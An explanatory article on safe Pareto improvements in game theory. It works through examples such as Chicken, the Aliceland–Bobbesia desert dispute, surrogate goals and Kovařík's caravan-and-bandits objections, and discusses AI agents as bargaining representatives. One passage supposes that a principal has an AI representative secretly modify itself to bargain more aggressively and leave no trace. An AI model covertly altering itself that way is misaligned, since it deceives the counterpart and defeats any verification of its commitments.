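# When safe Pareto improvements get adopted: how the surrounding game decides

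## What is a safe Pareto improvement, and what does it leave open?

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to how players play a game that leaves each of them at least as well off, however the original way of playing would have turned out. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several parties do, and its main use is in bargaining under threat. For example, two countries might claim the same oil field, or an extortionist might make demands of a shopkeeper. Nobody knows beforehand who will back down, or whether both sides will stand firm and seriously harm each other. An SPI reduces the harm of a standoff without affecting who backs down.

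Much of the current interest comes from research on AI, because software may be able to make binding promises that would not be believable from people. DiGiovanni (2026), in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, calls SPIs an unusually robust way to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems, but adds that nothing guarantees their adoption. Adoption can mean only that the players sign such a commitment, or that they also go on bargaining as they would have without it. An agreement that improves every outcome of a game may fail to be adopted in either sense, mostly for reasons outside the game.

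### Games, dominance and equilibrium

A game in matrix form lists the actions open to each player and assigns each player a payoff for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how much the player values that outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 1.

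One action strictly dominates another if it gives its player a higher payoff whatever the others do. Defecting strictly dominates cooperating here, since 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 1. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions from which no player can gain by changing only its own action, and in this game mutual defection is the only one. A move from one outcome to another is a Pareto improvement if no player loses by it. Both players gain by moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. If they can make binding promises, they can easily agree to this move, because both know what will happen without an agreement.

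Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each can dare or swerve, is a harder case. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use a version in which a driver who dares while the other swerves gets 5 and the other gets 1. Both get 3 if both swerve and −9 if they crash. In two of the equilibria, one driver dares and the other swerves; in a third, each dares at random with probability 1/6. The payoffs give no reason to expect one of these over another. Suppose somebody proposes a coin toss to decide who dares, worth 3 on average to each driver. If each expects the other to swerve, each expects 5 and turns the coin toss down. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that even a driver without this confidence has a reason to claim it, because the claim is itself a bargaining move.

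### Delegation and two assumptions

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, looked for an agreement that doesn't require predicting how the game will be played. In their setting, the principals are the parties whose interests are at stake. Each principal appoints a representative, which could be a person under contract or a computer program, to play the base game on its behalf. The base game is the single interaction that the agreement should improve. The principals trust their representatives to play well but cannot predict what they will do.

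Their example has two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with newly discovered oil. A commission in each country decides whether to demand the desert or refrain, and whether to send an army. If only one country sends an army, it gets 5 and the other gets −5, so sending an army strictly dominates not sending one. When both send armies, they go to war if both demand the desert, and each gets −3. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both refrain, each gets 1. The payoffs when neither sends an army are the same, except that if both demand the desert, there is no war and each gets 1.

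The two parliaments can now agree on new instructions. Each tells its commission to leave the army at home and to score a clash of unarmed demands at −3, as if it were the war. The commissions then face the same numbers as they would have with armies. If they would have gone to war, they now make rival demands without soldiers, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. In every other case the countries get what they would have got anyway. Each parliament makes its instruction conditional on the other's, since otherwise either could send an army against an unarmed neighbour.

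This argument rests on two assumptions about the representatives. The first is that they never play strictly dominated actions, and that removing those actions from the game does not change how they play what remains. The second is that they play isomorphic games isomorphically. Two games are isomorphic if their actions can be matched up so that each player's payoffs in one game are a fixed positive multiple of its payoffs in the other, plus a constant: u′ = m·u + b, with m > 0. Like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, this changes the numbers but not a player's preferences between gambles.

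Let Π(G) be the outcome that the representatives reach in game G. A game G′ is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) on G if every principal's payoff from Π(G′) is certain to be at least as high as its payoff from Π(G). The definition requires certainty rather than a comparison of expected payoffs because Oesterheld and Conitzer suppose that the principals cannot assign probabilities to what their representatives will do. The same reasoning applies when an outsider chooses the game. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) describes a friend who must pick which of two games Alice and Bob will play tomorrow.

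A thought experiment shows how weak the two assumptions are. Each representative owns a book that recommends an action for every possible game structure. Given a game, it removes the dominated actions, looks up the structure of what remains and plays the recommended action. Even if the two books differ and their advice is terrible, the representatives will play isomorphic games alike, and the SPI will improve on whatever they would have done without it.

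In the 2022 journal version, Oesterheld and Conitzer concede that the assumption that dominated actions can be struck out becomes implausible if the representatives can make further commitments of their own or play the game repeatedly. This matters because states and firms, the parties one would most like to see use an SPI, do both. Labels can matter too. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people facing several equilibria often settle on one that stands out because of context, which he called a focal point. Two games with identical payoffs can therefore have different focal points, but Oesterheld and Conitzer set context aside.

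### A worked example

Sauerberg and Oesterheld build an SPI for a variant of Chicken in which the second driver has one more action, Concede. Player 1 chooses the row, Player 2 the column, and each cell gives Player 1's payoff first.

| | Dare | Swerve | Concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| Swerve | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Player 2 always gets 0 from Concede and either 1 or 3 from Swerve, so Swerve strictly dominates Concede and ordinary play reduces to plain Chicken. But the outcomes with Concede have the largest total payoff, 8, which makes them useful to two players who can commit to sharing it.

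The players agree to settle the outcome through a token game, a device from the earlier *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025). Each writes down "dare" or "swerve", and they reveal their words together. The words matter only because the players have committed beforehand to act, and to pay each other, according to the pair that comes up. If Player 1 writes "dare" and Player 2 writes "swerve", they play Dare against Concede, for payoffs of 8 and 0, and Player 1 hands over 3. If the words are reversed, Player 1 hands over 5 instead, and if both write "swerve", it hands over 4. If both write "dare", a lottery gives a 5/12 chance of a real crash, and otherwise both swerve. That lottery is worth −2 to each player.

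| | "Dare" | "Swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| "Dare" | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| "Swerve" | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

The token game replaces every payoff v of plain Chicken with 0.5v + 2.5, so −9 becomes −2, 1 becomes 3, 3 becomes 4, and 5 stays at 5. The formula raises any payoff below 5, and plain Chicken has none above 5, so neither driver is worse off in any cell. Because the same formula applies to every payoff, the two games are isomorphic and have the same equilibria, including the one in which each driver dares with probability 1/6. That equilibrium is worth about 2.67 to each driver in plain Chicken and about 3.83 in the token game. A driver who is certain of winning expects 5 in both games, and so has no reason to refuse the token game or to prefer it.

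Softening the crash without the bookkeeping would leave both drivers worse off in the mixed equilibrium. If the crash payoff were −2 and all other payoffs of plain Chicken stayed the same, daring would be less dangerous relative to swerving, and each driver would dare with probability 2/5 instead of 1/6. Crashes would rise from about 3 percent of encounters to 16 percent, and each driver's expected payoff would fall from 2.67 to 2.2. The SPI avoids this because it reduces the gain from daring in step with the penalty for crashing.

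### Surrogate goals and overrides

The idea predates the formalism. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces it to unpublished work that Oesterheld did there in 2016. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017) introduced the term "surrogate goal" for a goal that an agent adds so that others will threaten that goal instead of what the agent originally cared about. In Baumann's example, Bob might threaten to kill Alice unless she pays. She changes herself so that she also cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere. Alice may well pay, as she might have before, but if she refuses and Bob carries out the threat, he makes the sphere and Alice stays alive.

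For this to work, Bob must believe that Alice really cares about the sphere. Baumann also wants the change to be threatener-neutral, meaning that it makes threats against Alice neither more nor less attractive. If it made threats less attractive, threateners would have a motive to punish people for adopting surrogate goals, and they would do so by harming what Alice originally cared about. If it made threats more attractive, it would invite extortion.

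*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a commercial example. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements against Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob tells his AI agent to care just as much about Alice burning $100 as about the advertisements. Threatening to burn the money then gives Alice the same leverage at the same cost, and carrying out the threat would not harm Bob. But this leaves her indifferent between the two threats, so she might still choose the advertisements. Bob could give her a reason to choose burning the money by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to the advertising threat.

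All these cases change what the representative cares about, or at least how it responds. The other way to implement an SPI is to leave the representative's aims unchanged and override a harmful outcome after it has acted. In DiGiovanni's example of a simulated war, the parties bargain as they always would, and if bargaining fails, they honour the result of a simulation instead of fighting. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, call this kind of override "renegotiation". The original programs choose their actions first, and if those actions would lead to an outcome that both sides could improve on, the commitment replaces it with a better one.

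Either way, somebody has to keep bargaining as if the old harm were still possible. A representative with a surrogate goal has its own reason to do this, because it really does want to avoid a burned banknote or a platinum sphere, but a representative that merely knows about an override has no such reason. Oesterheld and colleagues faced a small version of this problem when designing their agents. One of their methods translates a threat to burn money back into an ordinary threat, then passes it to a language model that hasn't been told about surrogate goals. They keep the steps separate partly because a model that was told the threat was harmless might be less likely to give in.

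### Where adoption can fail

An SPI guarantees that no player does worse than under the original way of playing the base game, assuming the same players take part and the same representatives bargain in the same way. But principals choose whether to sign, whom to appoint and whether to take part at all.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that players can adopt any SPI in a Nash equilibrium of a larger game, in which each principal submits a program that can read the other's. The proof requires that the original way of playing gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself if its opponents tried to minimize its payoff. In such an equilibrium, Aliceland could submit a program that plays the new game if Bobbesia's program is identical, and otherwise sends the army with a demand. Bobbesia then does best to submit the same program. But the larger game can have other equilibria. DiGiovanni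 also restates a difficulty that Oesterheld calls the justification gap, which is that an SPI is better for everybody than the default instructions, but one player might do better still with a third set.

Players may also want different SPIs. In Chicken with Concede, the formulas 0.5v + 2.5 and 0.6v + 2.2 both give an SPI. When one driver dares and the other swerves, the first formula gives them 5 and 3, and the second gives them 5.2 and 2.8. A player that expects to win will hold out for the second, so the players are bargaining again, now over which SPI to use.

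A player can also sign the agreement and then change its bargaining policy, meaning how readily its representative demands, resists or gives in. In the desert example, the agreement has the commissions treat a clash of demands as worth −3, but each country actually receives 1. A country therefore gets more by demanding than by refraining, whether its neighbour demands (1 rather than 0) or refrains (2 rather than 1). A parliament that foresees this would want a commission that always demands. DiGiovanni compares the problem to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks, and notes that a counterpart who anticipates higher demands will refuse to take part.

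The token game is less exposed, since its payoffs are real and keep their proportions. But the agreement halves only the payoffs in the matrix. Suppose each driver also gains 0.5 in reputation whenever it dares. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver would then dare about 21 percent of the time in the original game and 25 percent in the token game, because the reputation gain is now larger relative to the other payoffs.

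Finally, the agreement may change who plays. Suppose Player 2 can stay at home for a payoff of 3, its outside option, in which case Player 1 gets 5. If both expect the mixed equilibrium, Chicken is worth 2.67 to Player 2, so it stays at home. The token game is worth 3.83, so it plays. Player 1 now gets 3.83 instead of 5, although the agreement lowered no payoff in any cell of the game. In an example by the researcher Vojta Kovařík, the base game is a single ambush of a caravan by bandits, and an agreement that makes ambushes bloodless could change how many ambushes there are.

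## What happens when signing becomes one move in a larger game?

In the main example of Kovařík's 2021 report, *Formalizing Objections against Surrogate Goals*, a merchant sends a caravan through a forest where bandits live. The merchant and the bandit leader are the principals, and the people who meet on the road are their representatives. Kovařík uses this example to show how an agreement can improve every outcome of an ambush and still leave the bandits worse off than if nobody had thought of it.

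### The ambush

The caravan stands to make $10, and food costs each side $1. If the bandits leave the caravan alone, they forage instead of buying food, so the caravan gets 9 and the bandits get 0. If the bandits ambush the caravan and it gives in, the commotion ruins $2 worth of goods and the two sides split the remaining $8, which leaves each with 3 after paying for food. If the caravan resists, the fight destroys all the goods and injures both sides, and each gets −2. (Readers who expect bandits to take everything can imagine that the caravan slips past them half the time.) The caravan's payoff comes first in each cell.

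| | Demand | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Give in | 3, 3 | 9, 0 |
| Resist | −2, −2 | 9, 0 |

In one equilibrium, the bandits demand and the caravan gives in. Giving in gets the caravan 3 instead of −2, and demanding gets the bandits 3 instead of 0. In the other equilibria, the bandits leave the caravan alone because it would resist with a probability of at least 3/5. At exactly 3/5, an ambush is worth 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 2 = 0 to the bandits, the same as foraging. Kovařík takes the equilibrium with ambushes as the default because bandits who never ambush anyone have little reason to be bandits.

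### Leaving the weapons at home

An SPI needs a less harmful version of the same ambush, so Kovařík adds two actions that were always possible but nobody would normally choose. The bandits can make their demand unarmed, and the caravan can decide to give in whether or not the bandits are armed.

| | Demand armed | Leave alone | Demand unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give in only if armed | 3, 3 | 9, 0 | 9, −1 |
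| Resist | −2, −2 | 9, 0 | 9, −1 |
| Give in always | 3, 3 | 9, 0 | 4, 4 |

If a caravan refuses an unarmed demand, it keeps all its goods and the bandits lose the dollar they spent on food. If it gives in, there is no commotion, so the two sides split the full $10 and each has $4 after paying for food.

The caravan has no reason to always give in. Compared with giving in only to armed bandits, always giving in does equally well when the bandits are armed or absent, and worse when they are unarmed (4 instead of 9). Once that strategy is ruled out, an unarmed demand always gets the bandits −1, while leaving the caravan alone gets them 0. The caravan's strategy has to be ruled out first, because an unarmed demand is the bandits' best action against a caravan that always gives in. This is an exception to Kovařík's claim that the bandits have a better option than an unarmed demand against any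 fixed strategy of the caravan.

The argument also has to assume slightly more than Oesterheld and Conitzer do. They assume only that representatives ignore strictly dominated actions, and no action in this table strictly dominates another. "Give in only if armed" weakly dominates "Give in always", meaning it ties in two columns and does better in the third.

Under the SPI, the bandits leave their weapons at home and the caravan stops distinguishing between armed and unarmed demands. Both sides act as if the bandits were armed, so they use the base game's payoffs of 3 each if the caravan gives in and −2 each if it resists. The representatives should therefore behave as they would have in an armed ambush, although the principals actually receive different payoffs.

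| What the representatives do | Payoffs without the SPI | Payoffs with the SPI |
|---|---|---|
| Bandits demand, caravan gives in | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Bandits demand, caravan resists | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |
| Bandits leave the caravan alone | 9, 0 | 9, 0 |

Neither side loses in any row, so this is a safe Pareto improvement. But when the caravan resists, the bandits gain only 1, because they avoid injury, while the caravan gains 11. In the desert example, a clash of unarmed demands left both countries with 1. Here it leaves the caravan with 9, as much as if the bandits had never come.

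### The merchant reconsiders

The table of gains treats the representatives' behaviour as fixed. Kovařík next lets the principals choose it in a meta-game, where they decide how to instruct their representatives and whether to use the SPI. To keep the game small, Kovařík assumes that the merchant is always willing to sign and that the bandits always make a demand. The merchant chooses whether to tell the caravan to give in or resist, and the bandit leader chooses whether to use the SPI.

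| | Don't use the SPI | Use the SPI |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct to give in | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Instruct to resist | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

Using the SPI is strictly dominant for the bandit leader, who gets 4 instead of 3 if the caravan gives in and −1 instead of −2 if it resists. The merchant can work this out and expects unarmed bandits. Resisting them is worth 9 and giving in is worth 4, so the merchant tells the caravan to resist. The only equilibrium is therefore the bottom right cell, where the merchant gets 9 and the bandits get −1. Before the SPI existed, each side got 3.

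It was hard to say which of several equilibria the drivers in Chicken would reach, but the meta-game's outcome is predictable as long as the bandit leader avoids a strictly dominated choice and the merchant expects this. Neither of them has made a mistake, since the bandit leader would be worse off refusing the SPI while the caravan resists, and the merchant would be worse off giving in to people without weapons.

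The SPI's formal guarantee also still holds, since the bandits lose less to a caravan that resists if they come unarmed. But without the agreement, the merchant would have had no reason to send such a caravan. The bandit leader cares about how −1 compares with the 3 that the bandits used to get, and the definition of an SPI doesn't cover that comparison.

Both principals sign, but the merchant changes the caravan's bargaining policy. If both signed and the caravan bargained as before, each side would get 4 (the top right cell). Both would prefer this to the old result, but the merchant can get 9 by changing the policy.

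Restoring the bandits' option to leave the caravan alone would reduce their loss but not eliminate it. Against a caravan that resists, they would rather forage, with a payoff of 0, than make an unarmed demand, with a payoff of −1. Every equilibrium would then give them 0, which is still less than 3. They could also give up banditry altogether, an outside option that Kovařík treats separately.

Because the agreement stops the waste, the two sides together get 8 in the new equilibrium, up from 6. The merchant could therefore pay the bandits 4 and keep 5, leaving both at least as well off as they were originally. Kovařík mentions side-payments as a possible remedy but says the details are unclear. The payment would have to be part of the contract, because a merchant whose caravan has already passed safely has no reason to pay.

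### Another case of blackmail

The result extends beyond the caravan example. Kovařík's report also describes a blackmail game in which someone threatens to shoot a victim who doesn't pay. If the threatener is committed to the threat, a victim who pays loses 10 and the threatener gains 10. If the victim ignores the threat, the victim loses 100 and the threatener loses 20. The SPI replaces the gun with a water gun, which the victim is supposed to fear as much as a real one. The payoffs when the victim pays stay the same, but if the victim ignores the threat, each of them now loses only 1.

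If the victim can reconsider as the merchant can, and we ignore bluffs, a victim facing a water gun would rather lose 1 by ignoring the threat than lose 10 by paying. A threatener who used to get 10 now gets −1. But this game has a second equilibrium, in which the threatener keeps the real gun and the victim pays. The threatener gets 10 from a paying victim with either weapon, so has nothing to gain by switching.

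The caravan game lacks an equilibrium of this kind only because unarmed robbery avoids ruining $2 of goods. If giving in to unarmed bandits also gave each side 3, the bandits could stay armed instead of signing, and the caravan could go on paying. The small gain from a peaceful robbery makes signing irresistible to the bandits, but once they sign, they lose much more than they hoped to gain.

### What the other side can check

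The result can be different if the principals submit programs that can read each other, as in Oesterheld and Conitzer's larger game. Their proof requires that each side's old payoff be at least as high as the payoff a hostile opponent could hold it to. The old payoffs of 3 each meet this condition, since a merchant could hold the bandits to 0 by resisting, and the bandits could hold the merchant to 3 by coming armed. The peaceful robbery, worth 4 to each side, is therefore an equilibrium of the game between programs.

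The bandit leader could submit a program that sends unarmed bandits if the merchant's program matches, and armed bandits otherwise. A merchant who switched to a program that always resists would then meet armed bandits and get −2. Giving in to them would still get the merchant only 3. The merchant's program could likewise resist if the bandits' program didn't match, so the bandit leader couldn't gain by switching either.

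This doesn't contradict Kovařík's result, because the bandits' choice of weapons can depend on the merchant's instructions in the game between programs but not in Kovařík's meta-game. A merchant who turns to resistance in the meta-game therefore still meets unarmed bandits.

Reading the instructions may not be enough in practice. Oesterheld and Conitzer allow a program to tell a capable representative to play a certain game and let the representative decide how. So a merchant could submit exactly the expected program and hire a more stubborn caravan leader to carry it out. This can't happen in their model, because each principal's representative is fixed from the start.

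Kovařík supposes that representatives can also prove facts about themselves, for instance that they have no further instructions and that they would play the new game exactly as they would have played the old one. The stubborn caravan leader could honestly prove both. This leader resists unarmed bandits and would have resisted armed ones too. But the bandits would need to know whether the merchant would have hired the same leader if nobody had invented the SPI.

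The principals' ignorance may offer some protection, since a principal who can't tell which instructions would lead to which results can't easily exploit an agreement. But the merchant in the meta-game doesn't need to understand the fine points of bargaining to see that a caravan shouldn't hand over half its goods to unarmed people. Kovařík also declines to assume that principals can never calculate a policy's value, because they may be choosing whom to appoint.

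### As if the agreement did not exist

Kovařík concludes that an SPI needs a further assumption to work fully as intended. Outside the situation it covers, principals and representatives must act, at least for strategic purposes, as if SPIs did not exist. The assumptions about dominated actions and isomorphic games don't guarantee this. They ensure that a representative plays the same way in the armed and the unarmed ambush, but its policy in both can still depend on whether people in its world use SPIs.

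A principal might break the assumption on purpose by having an AI representative modify itself to bargain more aggressively and leave no trace of the change. But the assumption can also fail without anyone intending it. A merchant might equip every caravan with the SPI and later begin to prefer tougher caravan leaders because conflicts have become less damaging, perhaps without being aware of the reason. If merchants choose their leaders partly at random, those who happen to choose tougher ones may prosper, and the practice may spread.

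The requirement is older than Kovařík's report. Baumann wrote in 2017 that Alice should ideally respond to threats the same way after adopting her surrogate goal as she did before. Kovařík extends the requirement to everything that happens around the threat and works out what follows if the parties don't meet it. Several other objections are closely related. For example, someone who fears water guns as much as real ones might spend money campaigning to ban water guns. Kovařík suggests an agent that fears a water gun only if the person holding it has signed the agreement with that agent. An override may avoid the problem altogether, since it leaves the agent's aims unchanged.

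Whether threats stay as attractive as before (threatener-neutrality) also depends on the assumption that the caravan's policy stays the same. If it does, using the SPI can only help the bandits, but once the merchant adjusts it, robbing caravans becomes unprofitable. Many readers will welcome this, but it also gives the bandits a reason to oppose the agreement or to look for something the caravan hasn't protected.

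### The Surrogate Fairy

Kovařík also describes a setting in which the assumption holds. The caravan and the bandits are already on their way, and nobody can recall them or change their orders. Whatever they decide will be binding. A Surrogate Fairy, whose existence nobody had suspected, then appears and offers the merchant and the bandit leader a contract. If both sign, she will replace certain bad outcomes with others that are at least as good for everyone.

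As in the meta-game, the bandit leader signs, because the contract gives the bandits 4 instead of 3 if the caravan has orders to give in, and −1 instead of −2 if it has orders to resist. But this time the merchant can't respond, since the caravan has already left with orders suited to armed bandits. In the default equilibrium those are orders to give in, so each side gets 4.

The timing of the offer is essential. If the fairy had made it a day earlier, the merchant could have changed the orders before the caravan left. A merchant who merely expected an offer, perhaps because the fairy had visited before, could have done the same. Real agreements are rarely secret, and an SPI that many people use can hardly be a surprise.

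One reader of Kovařík's report objected that the caravan doesn't need a joint contract. It could promise on its own to treat toy guns like real ones. Its members would fall down when hit, play dead until the robbery was over, and resist toy guns exactly as often as real ones. If the bandits kept their real guns, the caravan would be no worse off than before. The bandits would no longer need to sign, but the promise to resist equally often is the same as-if requirement, which the merchant alone would now have to meet.

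A merchant who could make such promises might prefer to publicly bind the caravan to resist every demand. The bandits would then do best to leave it alone, and the merchant would get 9 without any SPI. Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss this kind of objection to SPIs that only one player has to adopt. They answer that the other players may be determined to resist commitments that clearly leave them worse off, as many people are out of a sense of fairness. A player might also want a reputation for resisting coercion, whereas Oesterheld and Conitzer expect a reputation for going along with SPIs to be an advantage. Bandits like this would attack the defiant caravan even if that left them worse off, and the merchant would then do better with the toy guns.

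### Oesterheld's reply

Oesterheld answered Kovařík in a comment on the report. He said that he, Conitzer and Baumann had been well aware of the requirement, though they had perhaps not said so enough, and that any of the existing examples would illustrate it. The desert example does, since each parliament gains by sending a commission that always demands. Kovařík agreed that the objections were not new and added a note saying so at the beginning of the report. The two therefore agree about the logic of the caravan example but disagree about how often real situations resemble it.

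Oesterheld accepts that the assumption can fail. He imagines that in twenty years he will hand his resources to an AI system that uses surrogate goals. If knowing this changes many of his decisions in the meantime, including how he trains the system, he has a problem. But he thinks cases without this problem are easy to find. An agent that changes its own goals immediately will make all its later decisions with the new goals. An SPI may also apply to an isolated interaction, where the principals have little else to adjust. And if the representative makes all the decisions, only the representative has to act as it would in a world without SPIs. The principals might arrange this through a contract that ties its pay to the payoffs of the new game.

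These cases show that the assumption can hold, but not that it usually does. Oesterheld conceded that his paper with Conitzer says little about when the assumption is realistic, and he wished Kovařík had discussed this in more detail. Kovařík claimed only that SPIs may work less well without the assumption than a reader of the paper would expect, not that they would be useless. He guesses, with 75 percent confidence, that SPIs will turn out to be a reformulation of informal methods people already use, with similar benefits and limits, though he calls this a wild guess. He adds that SPIs might work better for AI systems, which may be able to make more credible commitments and be more transparent to one another.

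## How do outside options change the result?

In Kovařík's meta-game, the bandit leader can choose how to rob the caravan but cannot stop robbing it. The leader ends up with −1, and bandits who lose on every robbery will eventually look for other work, so Kovařík adds an outside option for each side. The bandits can disband and become farmers for a payoff of 1, and the merchant can stay off the route for a payoff of 0.

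### Bandits who can farm

| | Don't use the SPI | Use the SPI | Farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct to give in | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 9, 1 |
| Instruct to resist | −2, −2 | 9, −1 | 9, 1 |
| Stay at home | 0, −1 | 0, −1 | 0, 1 |

Whatever the bandits do, the merchant does better by giving in than by staying at home, so the merchant sends the caravan. Once staying at home is ruled out, using the SPI strictly dominates not using it, as before. The merchant resists unarmed bandits, and the bandits get 1 from farming and −1 from robbery against a caravan that resists. They therefore become farmers, and the merchant gets 9.

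Kovařík gives "resist, farm" as the equilibrium, but it is one of a range of equilibria with the same payoffs. Nobody ambushes the caravan in these equilibria, so its orders don't affect the merchant's payoff. The orders must still tell it to resist with a probability of at least 3/5, or the bandits would go back to ambushing it.

The two sides now get 10 in total, compared with 6 before anyone thought of the SPI and 8 when the bandits had no outside option. The road is also safe. Few people would object to this result, but it isn't a Pareto improvement, because the former bandits still get 1 where they used to get 3.

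The bandits could also farm before the SPI, and they would have done so if they had expected the caravan to resist armed robbery at least 2/5 of the time. The game without the SPI therefore has equilibria in which they farm as well as one in which they rob. The SPI eliminates the robbery equilibrium because it makes resistance the caravan's best reply to robbery.

### Rangers who can leave

Kovařík then replaces the bandits with rangers who keep the forest clear of monsters. The payoffs stay the same, except that a merchant who sends a caravan through an unguarded forest gets −1 instead of 9. Kovařík doesn't say what a demand would be in this story, but it could be a toll that the rangers collect, by force if necessary.

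Under the SPI, the rangers collect the payment unarmed, so the merchant tells the caravan not to pay. The rangers would then lose money by staying, so they leave to farm. The merchant would now get −1 by sending a caravan and 0 by keeping it at home, so the merchant keeps it at home. The merchant ends up with 0 and the rangers with 1, although each side used to get 3.

Without the SPI, mutual withdrawal is an equilibrium because neither side gains by participating alone, but so is the arrangement worth 3 to each. With the SPI, mutual withdrawal is the only equilibrium.

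The two stories differ only in what happens to the merchant when the other side leaves. The encounter on the road has the same payoffs in both, so studying it alone would not show whether an SPI would make the road safe or close it. Kovařík gives another example like the rangers, an investor who might build a bridge over a river. One of his open questions is whether an SPI could defuse harmful threats without disturbing useful ones, such as those behind taxes and policing.

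### How much resistance keeps bandits away

This calculation uses the payoffs from Kovařík's report but does not appear in it. Suppose the bandits can earn w elsewhere and a share p of caravans resists. On average, an armed ambush earns the bandits 3(1 − p) − 2p = 3 − 5p, and an ambush under the SPI earns them 4(1 − p) − p = 4 − 5p. The bandits therefore stay away once p is at least (3 − w)/5 without the SPI, and (4 − w)/5 with it.

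| What the bandits earn elsewhere | Resistance needed without the SPI | Resistance needed with the SPI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (foraging) | 60% | 80% |
| 1 (farming) | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 20% | 40% |
| 3.5 | none | 10% |

For any w up to 3, the SPI raises the required resistance by 20 percentage points, because the SPI is worth exactly 1 to the bandits whether the caravan gives in or resists. It therefore affects their decision whether to come in the same way as a subsidy of 1 per ambush.

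The outcome depends on whether the merchants change how often they resist. If farming is worth 1 to the bandits and half of all caravans resist, an armed ambush is worth 0.5, so the bandits farm. If the merchants adopt the SPI and still resist half the time, an ambush is worth 1.5, so the bandits return and a merchant's average payoff falls from 9 to 6.5. If the merchants instead always resist unarmed bandits, the bandits keep farming.

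### When the agreement brings bandits to the road

If the bandits can earn between 3 and 4 elsewhere, the SPI can cause robberies that wouldn't otherwise happen. Suppose they can earn 3.5. Armed robbery gets them at most 3, so they never attempt it, even if every caravan would give in. Under the SPI, robbing a caravan that gives in gets them 4. They gain 0.5 by robbing it, and the merchant's payoff falls from 9 to 4.

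A merchant who foresaw this would refuse the agreement in advance. But once bandits are in the road, the merchant gets 3 by refusing and 4 by signing. Bandits will therefore come if they expect the merchant to sign and stay home if they expect a refusal. The merchant could protect itself with a binding promise never to sign.

The merchant could also tell its caravans to resist unarmed people, and it would be enough for one caravan in ten to do so. The freedom to change the caravans' orders, which spoiled the agreement in the meta-game, protects the merchant here. A merchant who kept the old orders to give in, as the SPI is supposed to require, would lose 5.

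Other merchants may still gain. If every caravan gives in, a merchant gains 1 from the SPI in each robbery that would have happened anyway and loses 5 in each new robbery. One new band of robbers for every five existing ones would cancel the benefit. If one caravan in ten resists, the SPI also prevents some fights, so the gain per old robbery rises to 2 and the loss per new one falls to 4.5. Canceling the benefit would then take four new bands for every nine existing ones. The more often bargaining breaks down, the more new threats an SPI can attract and still be worth having.

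### Why the guarantee doesn't carry over

The agreement is an SPI on the ambush, but it need not be one on the larger game in which the bandits also decide whether to come.

The SPIs described so far require the undominated actions of the two games to match up. In the larger game without the agreement, farming yields 3.5 and strictly dominates robbery. With the agreement, robbery can yield 4 and is no longer dominated. That leaves the bandits two undominated actions instead of one, so the actions of the two games can't be matched. The assumption that representatives play isomorphic games alike therefore doesn't apply, and neither does the guarantee that rests on it.

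Sauerberg and Oesterheld also define a "simple" SPI, which needs no matching. It requires every outcome that remains in the new game to be at least as good for everyone as every outcome that remains in the old one. The new game does not meet this condition either, since the merchant may get 4 instead of 9.

If farming is worth only 1, robbery is undominated in both games and the actions can be matched, but the payoffs can't. The agreement adds 1 to the bandits' payoff from robbery and nothing to their payoff from farming, so no formula m·v + b turns 3 into 4 and −2 into −1 while leaving 1 unchanged.

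An argument from one of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's proofs shows what an SPI on the larger game would look like. When the bandits farm, the merchant gets 9 and the bandits get 1, the largest total available. Neither side can get more there unless the other gets less, so the formulas must leave both payoffs unchanged. The bandits' 1 lies between the 3 and the −2 that they can get from armed robbery. A formula that kept the 1 fixed and raised the 3 would lower the −2, and one that raised the −2 would lower the 3, so the bandits' payoffs can't change at all. But 9 is the merchant's highest payoff, so the merchant's other payoffs can move up towards it.

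For example, the formula (2/3)v + 3 for the merchant gives this game:

| | Rob | Farm |
|---|---|---|
| Give in | 5, 3 | 9, 1 |
| Resist | 1.67, −2 | 9, 1 |

If the caravan gives in, the bandits rob it unarmed and hand back 1 of their 4. If it resists, a lottery decides whether there is a real fight, which happens about 69 percent of the time, and the bandits pay the merchant 0.31 either way. (The two sides could also agree to destroy something they value equally instead of fighting.)

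This agreement gives the bandits no new reason to come, so the resistance needed to keep them away stays at (3 − w)/5. It also gives the merchant no reason to change the caravan's orders, because giving in to robbers is still worth more than resisting. But it prevents less than a third of the fights, and the bandits gain nothing by signing.

### The price of deflecting a threat

The bandits' indifference is a problem because somebody has to persuade them to leave their weapons at home. In the comments on Kovařík's report, one commenter on the toy-gun promise warned that the bandits might attack more often if attacking became less bad for them, and suggested requiring them to make a toy-gun attack almost as bad for themselves as a real one. The reader who had proposed the promise agreed, but wanted toy guns to remain slightly better for the bandits so that they would have a reason to choose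 them, and accepted that the promise would then no longer be a Pareto improvement.

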